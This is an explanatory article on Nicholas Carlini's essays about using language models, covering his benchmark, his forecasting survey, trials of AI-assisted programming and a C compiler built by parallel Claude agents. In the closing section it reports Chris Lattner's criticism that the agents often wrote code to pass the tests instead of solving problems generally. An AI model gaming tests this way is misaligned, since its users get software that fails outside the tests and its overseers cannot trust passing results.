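# Nicholas Carlini's essays on using language models and on the future of AI

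## Carlini's early doubts and his survey of AI forecasts

Nicholas Carlini is a computer security researcher who specialises in attacks on machine learning systems. In 2024 and 2025 he published a series of pieces on his website about large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and can then answer questions and write code. The two main essays are *How I Use "AI"* (2024), in which Carlini describes what he was getting out of the models at the time, and *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), in which he considers how capable they might become. He puts "AI" in quotation marks because he dislikes the word. He uses it to mean LLMs, and keeps it so that people will find the posts.

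Carlini received his doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2018 and then joined Google Brain, a research group that later merged into Google DeepMind. He describes his work as developing attacks that expose security and privacy risks. Much of it concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker changes so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but that cause a model to make mistakes such as labelling a photograph of a cat as guacamole. He has also shown that language models memorise some of their training data. By querying GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, he and ten co-authors recovered hundreds of items from its training text, including personal information.

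Carlini left Google in March 2025. In *Career Update* (2025) he wrote that DeepMind's leadership had made it steadily harder to get security papers approved for publication, and that he would spend a year at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He had also considered starting a security nonprofit and, briefly, applying for a faculty post. He chose Anthropic mainly for the chance to influence the design of large models before their release. He stayed longer than a year. The software developer Simon Willison, who follows Carlini's work on his weblog, still placed him at Anthropic in June 2026, when he passed on a news report that Carlini was to meet US Commerce Department officials about the company's models (Willison 2026). Carlini wrote the first essay as a Google employee and the second about a week before starting at Anthropic. When he wrote the last piece in the series, he worked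 for a company that sells LLMs, and he told readers in that piece that he stood to gain from their success.

### What he believed, and why he gave it up

Carlini calls himself a sceptic of all claims about new technology. He did not share the security field's enthusiasm for blockchains, and he was indifferent when people first told him that LLMs would change his daily work. His research gave him further grounds for doubt. In a 2024 interview with the podcast Latent Space, he said that his day job was to show that people probably should not use these models in many situations, and that he hoped this would give him some credibility when he said they were useful anyway. That hope seems fair, because his work shows that he knows about the flaws, though finding flaws does not by itself make anyone a good judge of usefulness.

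Carlini's earlier opinion was much harsher. Reviewing talks he gave between about 2018 and 2021, he found that he had treated language models as toys, perhaps useful for single tasks such as translation or judging the sentiment of a sentence, but never as general-purpose tools. GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not change his mind, and neither did PaLM, a model from his employer, Google, with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). He found PaLM's ability to explain jokes cute. PaLM appeared in April 2022, so his scepticism must have lasted at least some months after the talks.

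He had two technical reasons, both based on the fact that an LLM learns by repeatedly guessing the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. He thought it obvious that a program trained this way could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He was also fairly certain that next-token guessing would not lead an LLM to build any internal model of the world, so he concluded that it would never be more than a simple statistical predictor.

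The first of these was specific enough to test, and it proved wrong. By 2023 Carlini was building a quiz website with GPT-4 in a conversation that ran to 30,000 words. The second is harder to judge. He had argued that the models' abilities would stay limited because they lacked a world model, and that limit did not hold. Either the models do form some picture of the world, or they can do a great deal without one. Carlini does not settle which, and he has little need to, because he judges a model by whether it performs useful tasks. On the main point he writes, "I was wrong. I have changed my mind." He makes the admission to show readers with firm views in either direction that they are allowed to change their minds.

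### A benchmark made from his own work

On 19 February 2024, before any of the essays, Carlini released a collection of nearly 100 tests in *My benchmark for large language models*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Carlini took his tasks from his own chat history, whereas most benchmarks of the time resembled homework or exams. When a request depended too much on its context to be scored automatically, he replaced it with a question that kept its essence. Most of the tests require a model to start a new programming project from a description, change existing code, or find a fact that is hard to put into search keywords.

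In the American flag test, for example, the program sends the model a one-line request for C code that draws an American flag as a bitmap image. Models tend to surround code with pleasantries and explanation, so the program extracts the first block of code and discards the rest. It then compiles and runs that code in a container, an isolated environment that protects the computer from whatever the model has written. The code should produce an image file, which the program sends to a second model that can read images, asking what flag it shows. The test passes if the reply contains "United States" or "USA". Carlini had wanted a flag-drawing program as a starting point for an entry in a contest for deliberately unreadable C code.

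The method has two obvious gaps. A model can pass because it memorised somebody else's flag program, and the verdict depends on how well the second model reads the image. Carlini openly accepts the first gap because he wants the right answer and does not mind where it came from. He also refuses to coax the models with elaborate instructions, because he does not do so in ordinary use. The scores therefore measure what one programmer gets by typing a question more than they measure the most that a model can do.

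Some of the early results show what language models could do in early 2024. Carlini was surprised that several models could work out that a garbled line of JavaScript lists the first 20 prime numbers. Very few could explain the C expression `-~++*x--`, which evaluates to two more than the value that x points to and then moves the pointer back by one. None recognised uuencoding, an obsolete way of writing files as text. Nearly all failed to write a program in an assembly language he had invented, but the rare successes made him think that this was just becoming possible.

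Carlini built the system so that other people could add their own tests, and some took up the idea. The programmer ezyang (2025) called the benchmark an "existence proof" that people can choose between models by running private tests on each new release. The hosts of Latent Space said another advantage is that developers find it harder to tune a model to one user's test.

### The order of the series

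Carlini planned a series of three parts but wrote five. The essay on use came out on 1 August 2024 as part 1, and the forecasting survey followed on 25 November as part 2. Early in 2025 he reported on the answers in part 2.5, and on 13 March he published the essay on the future as part 2.75. He said part 3, on harms, would follow "in a month or so", but *Are large language models worth it?* (2025) appeared eight months later, on 19 November. It is an extended version of a keynote talk he had given the month before at a conference on language models.

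### The survey

In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), Carlini complains that people state confident opinions about AI in a form that nobody can check. For example, the claim that AI can never reason cannot be proved wrong, unlike the claim that no AI system will ever beat a human at Go. He criticizes enthusiasts for the same reason, because they promise systems as smart as people with doctorates without naming an exam that such a system would pass.

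He therefore wrote about 30 questions with checkable answers, looking ahead to 2027 and 2030, on topics including competitive programming, US unemployment and the price of a million words from a model. Half were yes/no questions, which respondents answered with a probability. For the other half, they gave a 90% confidence interval, meaning a range they were 90% sure would contain the true answer. An "AI system" could search the internet, run programs or use a calculator, but could not have human help. Respondents could skip questions and stay anonymous. Those who left an address would be emailed a reminder of their answers every January from 2026 to 2030.

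Carlini asked for probabilities and ranges to measure calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated person gives a 70% chance to each of many events, about 70% of them happen, and about 90% of that person's 90% intervals contain the answer. Good calibration alone doesn't show that someone knows anything about AI, because a person could achieve it by giving absurdly wide ranges nine times in ten and absurdly narrow ones the tenth time. But poor calibration does show that a person knows less than they think.

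Ordinarily one has to wait for the answers to find out whether forecasters are overconfident, but Carlini's report on the survey contains an exception. If 100 people give calibrated 90% intervals, about 90 of the intervals should contain the answer. On the competitive programming question, at most half of them could, whatever the answer turned out to be. Suppose that 50 people say "between 10 and 20" and the other 50 say "between 30 and 40". No answer falls in both ranges, so at most 50 people can be right. In general, the share of people who can be right is limited to the largest share of intervals that contain any single answer. If that limit is far below 90%, the group is overconfident on the question, and one can say so years before the answer is known.

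This argument is stronger about the one question than about the people who answered it. Calibration is measured over all of a person's forecasts, and a calibrated person will miss on some of them. With 15 range questions and 100 respondents there are 1,500 intervals, of which about 150 should miss. A question on which at least 50 people miss accounts for at least a third of those expected misses. The group could still be calibrated if it did better on the other questions, although this becomes hard to believe if several questions show the same split. The minimum of 50 misses also doesn't show whether more people expected too much or too little, and the two groups may be equally large.

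The respondents were people who read Carlini's website, or followed a link to it, and cared enough to fill in a long form. They are probably better informed about LLMs than most people, so their overconfidence is interesting, but it doesn't show how overconfident programmers or the public are. None of the questions had resolved when Carlini wrote his report, so he could show that many respondents would be wrong but not which ones.

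The yearly emails can supply part of what is missing, but they will give any single respondent little evidence. A perfectly calibrated person who answers 15 independent range questions will still miss three or more almost one time in five. The questions are also not independent, because a year of fast progress would push many of the answers the same way. Respondents should be able to tell if their ranges contain the right answer only half the time, but probably not if they contain it 80% of the time.

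A comparable survey for 2025, run by the AI Digest, has already been graded and gives some idea of what to expect. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, its questions followed a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and abilities then surge. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project, which studies such scenarios, compared its own staff with the full field of 413 forecasters. The combined forecast underestimated the rise in scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and overestimated the growth in public attention to AI. Even the staff member who came tenth overall had expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software.

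Timing also affected the rankings. Daniel Kokotajlo, also on the staff, came 41st overall but eighth among the 138 people who answered before OpenAI announced o3, a model that works through many intermediate steps before it replies. Carlini's survey opened a few weeks before that announcement, so anyone who grades it will also need to account for when each person answered.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisits a 2016 survey in which the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 experts when AI would reach various milestones. Checked some years later against their 90% intervals, the experts had been wrong only about the video game Angry Birds. The article then casts doubt on this success in light of a second survey, from 2022. Even taken at face value, the result would not contradict Carlini's finding of overconfidence, because a combined forecast reflects disagreement among the experts and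 so can be suitably wide even when each expert's own range is too narrow.

In November 2025, Carlini said that he still could not tell whether progress was about to stall or would continue until LLMs could do almost anything. He recommended writing if-then statements in advance to keep one's future self honest. In his example, he might support the wide release of models that anyone can download and run, as long as they cannot easily help someone make something as harmful as a nuclear weapon. A person who thinks models will never become that dangerous can still agree to this statement, and if models do, that person has already written down what to do.

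## "How I Use 'AI'": fifty conversations from ordinary work

Carlini makes a narrow claim in the first essay, that language models, as they stood in August 2024, were already useful to him. He says they made him "at least 50% faster" at writing code for research and side projects, and calls them the largest single improvement to his productivity since the internet. For a random programming task from his job, he would probably choose a good model over internet access more than half the time.

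Carlini was writing against people who said that LLMs contribute nothing and would soon disappear without any effect. Willison found it surprising that calling the tools useful was still controversial almost two years after the launch of ChatGPT. Carlini also disagreed with those who expected models to replace all programmers within a year, but he didn't try to refute them.

Carlini deliberately makes no argument about future models. He acknowledges harms such as disinformation, surveillance and job losses, but leaves them for the last part of the series. He calls the ethics of training questionable at best, because companies used people's data without permission and paid some workers very little. He accepts that models invent facts and fail badly on unfamiliar input, and argues only that they can be useful anyway, so a reader could accept all fifty examples and still think that companies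 should never have built the models.

### Why he used his own chat history

Carlini answers sceptics with transcripts from jobs he needed to get done, so readers can see the request, the reply and what he had to ask for next. He had released his benchmark five months earlier and could have cited its scores, but someone who doubts that a test resembles real work will doubt the scores too. He says he hopes to exhaust sceptical readers with example after example.

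Carlini also objects when critics dismiss LLMs because they can't count the words in a sentence or multiply two-digit numbers. He was once advised to judge job candidates by what they can do, and he applies the same standard to LLMs. He can't count to ten in Mandarin or write more than a basic query in the database language SQL, but nobody would call him useless for that. This is a good answer to the claim that LLMs are worthless, because users choose which tasks to give them. It helps less when users can't tell in advance which tasks will go wrong. A person who speaks no Mandarin will normally say so, whereas the models of 2024 often gave wrong answers as confidently as right ones.

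### The kinds of work

Carlini sorts his uses into two broad groups, help with learning and automation of boring tasks, and considers them about equally important. Help with learning lets him do things he would have found hard, and automation leaves him more time for the problems he is good at.

He uses models as tutors for tools that are new to him but familiar to thousands of other people. He also uses them to start projects, because he has disliked blank screens since childhood, when he would ask his father to write the first lines. With a Raspberry Pi Pico W, a small programmable circuit board, he first asked for a program that blinks a light, then for one that connects to wifi, and worked up from there. Models have replaced almost all of his web searches for setting up new software and about half of those about error messages. He also asks them for facts, such as whether 1.44 MB floppy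 disks are double-sided, and uses them as an API reference, asking how to call a particular function. *Saw this post*, a note by a reader who works much as he does, gives the example of asking how to use `urlencode` in Python.

The boring tasks include simplifying other people's code, converting programs from one language to another and writing scripts that Carlini will run once. He pasted in several hundred lines of C++ from Golly, a program for running Conway's Game of Life, and asked for a short version that did only the one thing he needed. He then asked for a way to call it from Python, and the result ran about 100 times faster than his original Python code. He classes many such jobs as problems with known solutions, because someone has already done almost everything he needs. When he wanted to know which simple radio transmitters people use, he thought a model was ideal because he wanted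 the median human answer.

He has no transcripts of fixing common errors because he automated the process. Whenever a program fails on his computer, his text editor sends the error to a fast model and requests an explanation and a patch in parallel. He can usually still fix the bug better himself, but the patch occasionally corrects a typo that would have taken him a long time to find.

The remaining category is complete applications, and its main example is also the longest conversation.

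### Four of the conversations

In 2023 Carlini asked GPT-4 to build a web quiz in which visitors estimate how likely GPT-4 is to answer each question correctly. He asked for it in Flask, a Python library for making websites. His first message listed the pages, the data to store and the scoring rule. The rule was log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a visitor gave to what actually happened. Someone who says 90% loses about 0.1 points if GPT-4 gets the question right and 2.3 if it gets it wrong. The model returned about 60 lines of server code and, when he asked, the web pages to go with it. He then added features a message or two at a time, including letter grades and a chart of other players' scores.

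A lot went wrong over the 30,000-word conversation. Some replies broke off mid-line, and he had to ask for the rest. The chart crashed when there were too few scores to draw a curve, so he pasted in the error message with almost no comment. He could see on the screen that the line marking the player's score was horizontal when it should have been vertical. The final page was supposed to show each player's average log loss, but GPT-4 had averaged the raw guesses and labelled the result as log loss, a mistake that took more knowledge to catch. He also asked for grades that would fail 10% of players, but both versions he got give an F to only 5%, and he doesn't correct this in the conversation.

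Carlini says the quiz has had more than ten million page views. He attributes its popularity to the questions, and says that 99% of the code was basic web programming that anyone could have written. He is confident that he wouldn't have made the quiz without a model, because he had no interest in writing a web application from scratch. The quiz is therefore better evidence that models help people start projects than that they save time.

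In a much shorter example, Carlini had one line of Python that counts how often each character occurs in a file, and he asked for a faster version in C. The model returned about 30 lines that read the file one byte at a time and keep 256 counters, one for each possible byte. The two programs give the same counts for plain English text but differ on accented text, because the usual encoding stores a letter such as "é" as two bytes and the C program counts each byte separately. The model's reply included a warning about this, so Carlini could decide whether it mattered for his files.

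He sometimes asks for Rust, another fast language, when he expects the result to be easier to check for correctness. His Rust example supports that choice in a way he doesn't mention. The program uses a name it never imports and passes a single byte to a function that needs eight, so the compiler would reject it. The C program compiles but gives different answers on some files, and a user who skipped the warning might not find out for a long time.

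The third conversation concerns CUDA, Nvidia's system for running programs on graphics chips (GPUs). Carlini knew C and understood how the chips work, but had never learned how to run code on them. He wanted to compare a simple search on a GPU with someone else's optimised program for an ordinary processor. So he asked for code that treats every 32-bit number as a small formula, such as (a + b) × (c − d), and reports the one whose value is closest to 1729.

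He spotted the first problem, branching, by reading the code. GPU threads run in groups that carry out the same instruction together, so when threads in a group need different branches, the group has to run them one after another. He objected twice before the model produced a version that computes every possible result and then picks one. Next, the compiler rejected a function that GPU code may not call. The model replaced it but put it back in the next version, when he asked for decimal arithmetic, so he had to paste in the same error again.

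When the program finally ran, it printed "Closest value: 0". Carlini reported this as a fault, but the zero was correct, because the program was printing the distance from 1729 and an exact solution exists. The model responded by rewriting the code that coordinates the threads. In his next message, Carlini asked for a way to decode the number 1098815, which stands for (0 + 1) + 12³, or exactly 1729.

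A more serious error stayed in every version. The program tries only 2²⁴ of the 2³² possible 32-bit numbers, or one in 256. The error is easy to miss because an exact solution happens to lie in the part it searches. If Carlini had timed this program against the one for the ordinary processor, the GPU could have seemed up to 256 times faster than it was. He says that the code in this conversation is wrong a lot and that he only wanted a starting point, so he may well have corrected the range later.

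Carlini's main example of tutoring is Docker, which runs programs in containers. He had never used it, but he needed containers for a system that tests model-written code, apparently the one behind his benchmark. He thought he needed to understand about a tenth of Docker. He asked how to start a container, run a setup script inside it and list a folder's contents as a check. The reply was only an outline, so he asked for each step in detail. He then asked about the difference between two base systems, and then how to add Python and other software.

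When Carlini wanted to control the container from Python, the model gave him code that crashed because it set a file's modification time to a date written as text instead of a number. He pasted in the error, and the next version used the current time. Later he found that Docker needed administrator rights on his Linux machine. The model suggested a setting that avoids this, but warned that it gives the user equivalent powers. He asked for alternatives and learned about Podman, a similar tool that can run without those rights, then had the model translate his code.

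Tutoring is the use where people are least able to check the answers. A beginner will notice most mistakes with Docker because they stop the program. But Carlini wanted containers for safety, and a badly isolated container runs ordinary test programs as well as a properly isolated one. He had security training to rely on, which most people learning Docker from a chatbot lack.

### What "50% faster" amounts to

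A programmer who works 50% faster does one and a half times as much in an hour, so a three-hour task takes two hours, which is a third less time rather than half. Carlini's closing section supports this reading, because he says there that models improved his programming productivity by at least 50% on the average project.

The figure covers only programming. Suppose that coding takes up 40% of a 40-hour week, or 16 hours. At the higher speed, the same work takes 10 hours and 40 minutes, which saves 5 hours and 20 minutes, about 13% of the week. If coding takes up only 20% of the week, the saving is about 7%. Even a model that wrote all the code instantly could not save more than the time spent coding, so somebody who spends most of the day reading, planning or in meetings should expect a modest gain.

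Carlini estimated the 50% and did not time himself with and without a model. He started more than 2,000 conversations in twelve months. If he works about 2,000 hours a year and spends 40% of them coding, the estimate implies that he saved roughly 270 hours, or about eight minutes per conversation. That seems believable for someone who would otherwise be searching through documentation, even if many of the conversations led nowhere. But people can easily misjudge how long a task would have taken them without help, so the estimate could still be wrong.

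The estimate is also hard to apply to work that he would not otherwise have done. He thinks he could convert a Python program to C in an hour or two, but says he would never have bothered. If the model does it in ten minutes, he gets a faster program but spends ten more minutes than he would have without the model. That may be time well spent, but it doesn't save him two hours. The 10- to 100-fold speed-ups he reports from such conversions describe how fast the programs run, not how fast he writes them.

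### "Any undergraduate could do that"

One of the most common replies Carlini gets is that his examples are easy and that any computer science undergraduate could have learned to do them. He agrees that a student could have told him, after a few hours of searching, how to diagnose a CUDA error and which packages to reinstall, and could also have rewritten his program in C. But he has no student who will drop everything whenever he has a question, so he asks the model. He accepts that the models of the time could do only the easy parts of his job.

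This works as a defence of the models' usefulness. People pay for easy work all the time, and the objection is about whether the models are impressive, which Carlini wasn't arguing. Easy work also takes up much of an expert's day. Carlini says that much of his own work is unglamorous, and that he puts off tasks he knows will be tedious.

The comparison makes the models look better than they are in one respect. A student who spent a few hours on the CUDA program would have compiled it before handing it over, but in these conversations Carlini compiles and runs the code himself, pastes the errors back and decides whether the output makes sense. A fair comparison would count that time, along with the time he would spend explaining the job to a student and waiting for the result. The model is clearly the better choice for the character counter, since the request takes one sentence and checking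 the result takes a few minutes. A careful student might have been better for the GPU search, where an unnoticed mistake could have ruined the comparison he wanted to make.

### A list chosen by its author

Carlini needs only one real example to refute the claim that LLMs give no value to anyone, and he has plenty. But the fifty conversations don't show how often LLMs were useful to him. They are less than 2% of those he had in a year, and if only one in ten of 2,000 conversations had been useful, he would have had 200 to choose from. He says he left out most of the others because they repeat the same patterns or are hard to explain, but he also says there were plenty of failures. His use of the web versions grew by 30% between 2023 and 2024, so he evidently found them worth returning to. Readers have to rely more on his word for the claim about research code, because he had no research examples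 of simplifying code that he could share.

Carlini published the transcripts, so readers can check his judgement of them. Some of the successes contain errors he doesn't mention. He says the shortened Golly program worked flawlessly, but he had asked for output in a file type called macrocell, and the code writes a different type under the same file name. Golly can open both, so he may never have noticed or cared.

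In another case, Carlini had the low-level instructions of a Python program and asked a model to reconstruct the source code. He thought the model did a great job, but its working differs from the original. The original tests for option "3" twice, apparently by mistake, and then for option "4". In the model's working, the options are numbered consecutively from "0" to "5", so option "4" sets 100 steps instead of 150.

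In these conversations, Carlini mostly caught mistakes that stopped a program or looked wrong on the screen, and a few that he knew enough to look for. Several that produced believable output stayed in. This may matter little in a personal project, but it would matter more in code that other people rely on. His 50% figure also leaves out any time lost to such errors later.

Carlini admits that he may be an exception, but suspects that if models help someone who had programmed for 20 years before using one, they will help others too. A beginner has more to learn from a model used as a tutor, but might not have known that the quiz was averaging the wrong numbers. The hosts of Latent Space think senior staff gain more, because they have valuable work to move on to once the boring part is done, while entry-level jobs consist mostly of the boring part. Carlini is more hopeful about beginners,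 and writes that even the models of 2024 could let the vast majority of people solve meaningful tasks that were previously beyond them. His transcripts all come from one expert, so they can't show who gains more, but a beginner could have sent the many messages that contain only an error message.

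## Reactions to the 2024 essay and later evidence on its claims

*How I Use "AI"* spread widely on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, although Carlini avoids social media and announces new posts only by email list and RSS feed. He told Latent Space that he spent less than ten hours on the essay and did not expect so many people to like it.

Much of the praise came from programmers who already found LLMs useful, so it is weak evidence that Carlini changed anyone's mind. Willison (2024) wrote that Carlini's uses closely matched his own, especially the one-off scripts and the lessons in unfamiliar frameworks. He thought the essay captured the frustration of people who get value from the tools every day but keep hearing that the tools have none. Bryan Cantrill and Adam Leventhal invited Carlini onto *Oxide and Friends*, the computer company Oxide's podcast. The show notes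 call the post "terrific" and praise his advice on when to use a model. The hosts of Latent Space liked that he described his own work instead of giving an opinion about AI's potential.

Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher, made a similar case more angrily in *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*, which Willison (2025) recommended. Ptacek complained that extraordinarily talented people were spitefully doing work by hand that LLMs already did better.

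### The main objections

The objections to Carlini's essay are part of a wider dispute about programming with AI, and some of the best versions of them come from people who weren't writing about him. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and blogs as antirez, had published a similar account in January 2024. He let GPT-4 write throwaway Python scripts and used it to help him work in a language he had not used for ten years. But he feared that LLMs would at first help only people who already had an advantage, because using them well takes ability and discipline.

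Carlini shares some of this worry. He told Latent Space that he could check everything a model gave him but was very worried about people who would trust the output blindly. When the hosts mentioned research in which people wrote less secure code with an LLM's help, he defended that research. He still thinks non-experts can benefit when an answer is easy to check. Someone who fills in a spreadsheet by hand, for example, could ask for a formula and test it. This argument works well for formulas, but it is a poor answer to the problem of hidden faults, such as a badly isolated container.

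When a programmer misses an error, someone else may have to fix it. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) examines open-source projects before and after the 2021 preview of GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, and compares programming languages that Copilot officially supported with others. Output rose, but each proposed change needed more review and rework, which put more strain on a shrinking group of experienced contributors. Ptacek responds to complaints about bad AI code by saying that programmers have always been responsible for what they merge. That rule is sensible, but in these projects the experienced reviewers have to enforce it.

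Critics can also object that the tasks are too small to be good evidence about professional software. Carlini accepts that most of his projects are fairly small, and that someone at a company with 100 million lines of old code might not be able to work as he does. Sanfilippo's experience suggests that size is only part of the problem. In C, his specialty, the models almost never gave him acceptable solutions. He asked GPT-4 for a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that uses several hash functions to check whether an item is probably in a set. GPT-4 wrote two similar hash functions, although the filter needed a single function that could produce any number of different hashes. It did much better when he asked for that function by itself, so it could write the function but had failed to infer that the program needed it.

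Carlini's best reply is that a model that handles only routine work still helps him with hard problems, because it lets him keep his concentration. He says that 90% of what he does in research is work that a million people have done before. While working on a hard problem, he may need a standard routine, such as one that converts a graph from one format to another, and he loses his train of thought if he stops to write it. The published examples also make his use of models look simpler than it was. They leave out most of his debugging, which was one of his biggest uses but which strangers could not have checked.

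Carlini himself says that the usefulness of LLMs doesn't settle the ethical questions. A critic could argue that he can't separate the two subjects, because an essay that persuades people to use LLMs also brings customers to companies that trained on other people's data without permission. The best reply is that anyone weighing the harms against the benefits needs an accurate account of the benefits. Some harms also depend on the models working well. For example, Carlini's 2025 essay on harms, in a passage Willison quotes, describes malware that uses an LLM to read every file on a victim's computer and write a blackmail letter about that person's secrets.

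The remaining objection, that people are poor judges of their own speed, applies to those who find LLMs unhelpful as well as to those who, like Carlini, find them helpful. Armin Ronacher, who created the Flask library that Carlini used for his quiz, quotes a programmer named Glyph whose experiences with generative AI were "all extremely bad". Glyph admits that this is hardly evidence and asks how to settle the matter when other people report good experiences and there is little scientific data. Ronacher thinks he gets better results because he has learned over time how to use the tools.

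### Trials of programming with AI

The early experiments supported Carlini. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a more complex task and also found a significant gain in speed of about 21%.

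METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, got the opposite result with a more realistic test. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers and paid them $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed real tasks from their projects and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. When they allowed it, the programmer could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

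The programmers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, based on times the programmers reported themselves. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

An error of this size would erase nearly all of Carlini's gain. If he was 50% faster, his tasks took about 67% as long as they would have without a model. METR's programmers thought their tasks took 80% as long, but they actually took 119% as long, about one and a half times what the programmers believed. If Carlini was wrong by the same factor, his tasks took 99% as long. There is no reason to think he made exactly this mistake, but he offers no measurements that would rule it out.

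The models might well have helped Carlini more than they helped METR's programmers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. Those projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The programmers reported that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project and did worse in large codebases, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew more about. Carlini was new to Docker and to programming graphics chips, and often started from an empty file, so he had more to learn from a model and there was less existing code for the model to misinterpret. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with substantial speed-ups on small new projects and in unfamiliar code. They also warn against relying too much on any one explanation, because they examined 21 possible causes with only 16 programmers.

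Practice might explain why Carlini reported a gain and METR found a loss. Carlini had started more than 2,000 conversations in a year, whereas most of METR's programmers had tens to hundreds of hours of experience with LLMs and fewer than half had used Cursor before. Better models can't explain the difference, since METR's programmers mostly used newer models than he had. One of the researchers, in a reply that Willison quotes, accepts that some skills may appear only after hundreds of hours. But the researcher also points out that heavy users may get worse at programming without AI, which would make the tools seem more helpful even if the tools hadn't improved.

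METR began a second trial in August 2025, by which time many programmers had started using agents. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, running programs and reading their output itself. METR (2026) reported the results in February. They covered more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| Programmers | Time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
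|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same people, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero effect, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed the work on which AI would have saved the most time. Times were also hard to record for people who worked on something else while an agent was running. METR concludes that AI was probably speeding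 programmers up more than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

Surveys avoid these problems but again rely on self-reports, which can be inaccurate. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's first trial was under way in March 2025, and programmers in it felt faster with AI but were slower. The results don't contradict each other, since respondents estimated value and the trial measured time, but they are a reason for caution. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the trial. Epoch AI also warns against counting all the hours that AI-assisted work would have taken by hand, since people would not have done some of that work without AI, as with many of Carlini's side projects.

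A much larger trial may help show who benefits. Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian IT company to one of three groups. One group had no AI, one had Copilot with a small Claude model, and one also had stronger Claude models. Participants were to spend a day adding features to an application with unpublished code, and hidden tests were to score their work. The August 2026 registration describes the design but includes no results.

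This trial is closer to Carlini's situation than METR's was, because the code is unfamiliar. However, the researchers removed every task that the strongest model solved at its first attempt, so the results may understate AI's benefit on easy jobs like many of his. They also gave all employees without coding skills some form of AI and will count their score without it as zero, so any points those employees earn will count as a gain from AI. The comparison between experts and ordinary developers should be more informative, because the researchers assigned some people in both groups to work without AI.

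### The C compiler

In 2024 Carlini told Latent Space that he mostly made a model into an agent by copying and pasting error messages into it himself. By February 2026 he had left 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work together, without him, on a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. He wanted it to be good enough to compile Linux.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a simple system in which each agent worked in its own Docker container and started a new session whenever it finished a task. To claim a task, an agent wrote a small text file so that the others would choose something else. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because an agent with a faulty test will solve the wrong problem. He also kept the test output short. He had the agents run a small sample of the tests first, since Claude can't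 tell time and would otherwise spend hours running all of them.

The method stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, because they all ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by having his test program compile a random selection of the Linux files with GCC, an established C compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the result worked, the bug was not in Claude's share, and if it failed, the program could narrow down the search. The agents could then work on different bugs at the same time.

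The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. Carlini had started about that many conversations in a whole year before the 2024 essay. The agents produced 100,000 lines of Rust. The compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for three types of processor, as well as the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard test suites. Opus 4.5, the previous model, had produced a working compiler that could not handle any large project.

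Carlini also reports that the compiler relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and that its own assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, still had bugs. The programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. He tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs often broke something that had worked. The project left him both excited and uneasy. He used to break into companies' products for a living, and he worries about programmers releasing software they have never checked themselves.

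The compiler is impressive evidence of what agents could do, but it doesn't test the claim that LLMs save programmers time. Carlini chose the project to find the model's limits, whereas the fifty conversations came from tasks he wanted done. The project suited agents unusually well because good tests and a reliable compiler to compare against already existed. Carlini worked for Anthropic by then, so he was writing about his employer's product on the day of its release. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) warned readers to expect "key caveats". Anthropic did publish the code and its full history, so outsiders could examine them.

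Chris Lattner, who created the compiler system LLVM and the C compiler Clang, was especially well placed to assess the project. Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, calls it a milestone. He is impressed that the agents kept a sensible structure across a large system, and notes that most of the basic design was in place from the first major commit. He also praises the design documents. He compares the result to a "competent textbook implementation" that a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project.

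Lattner's main criticism was that the agents often wrote code to pass the tests when a human would have looked for a more general solution. He expected the compiler to do badly on programs outside its tests, and thought the bug reports supported this. This weakness is more serious than slow output, because users need a compiler to work on programs its developers have never seen. Lattner also found nothing new in the design. He concluded that the models of the time were good at combining known techniques when they had a clear measure of success, but struggled with the open-ended work that production software requires.

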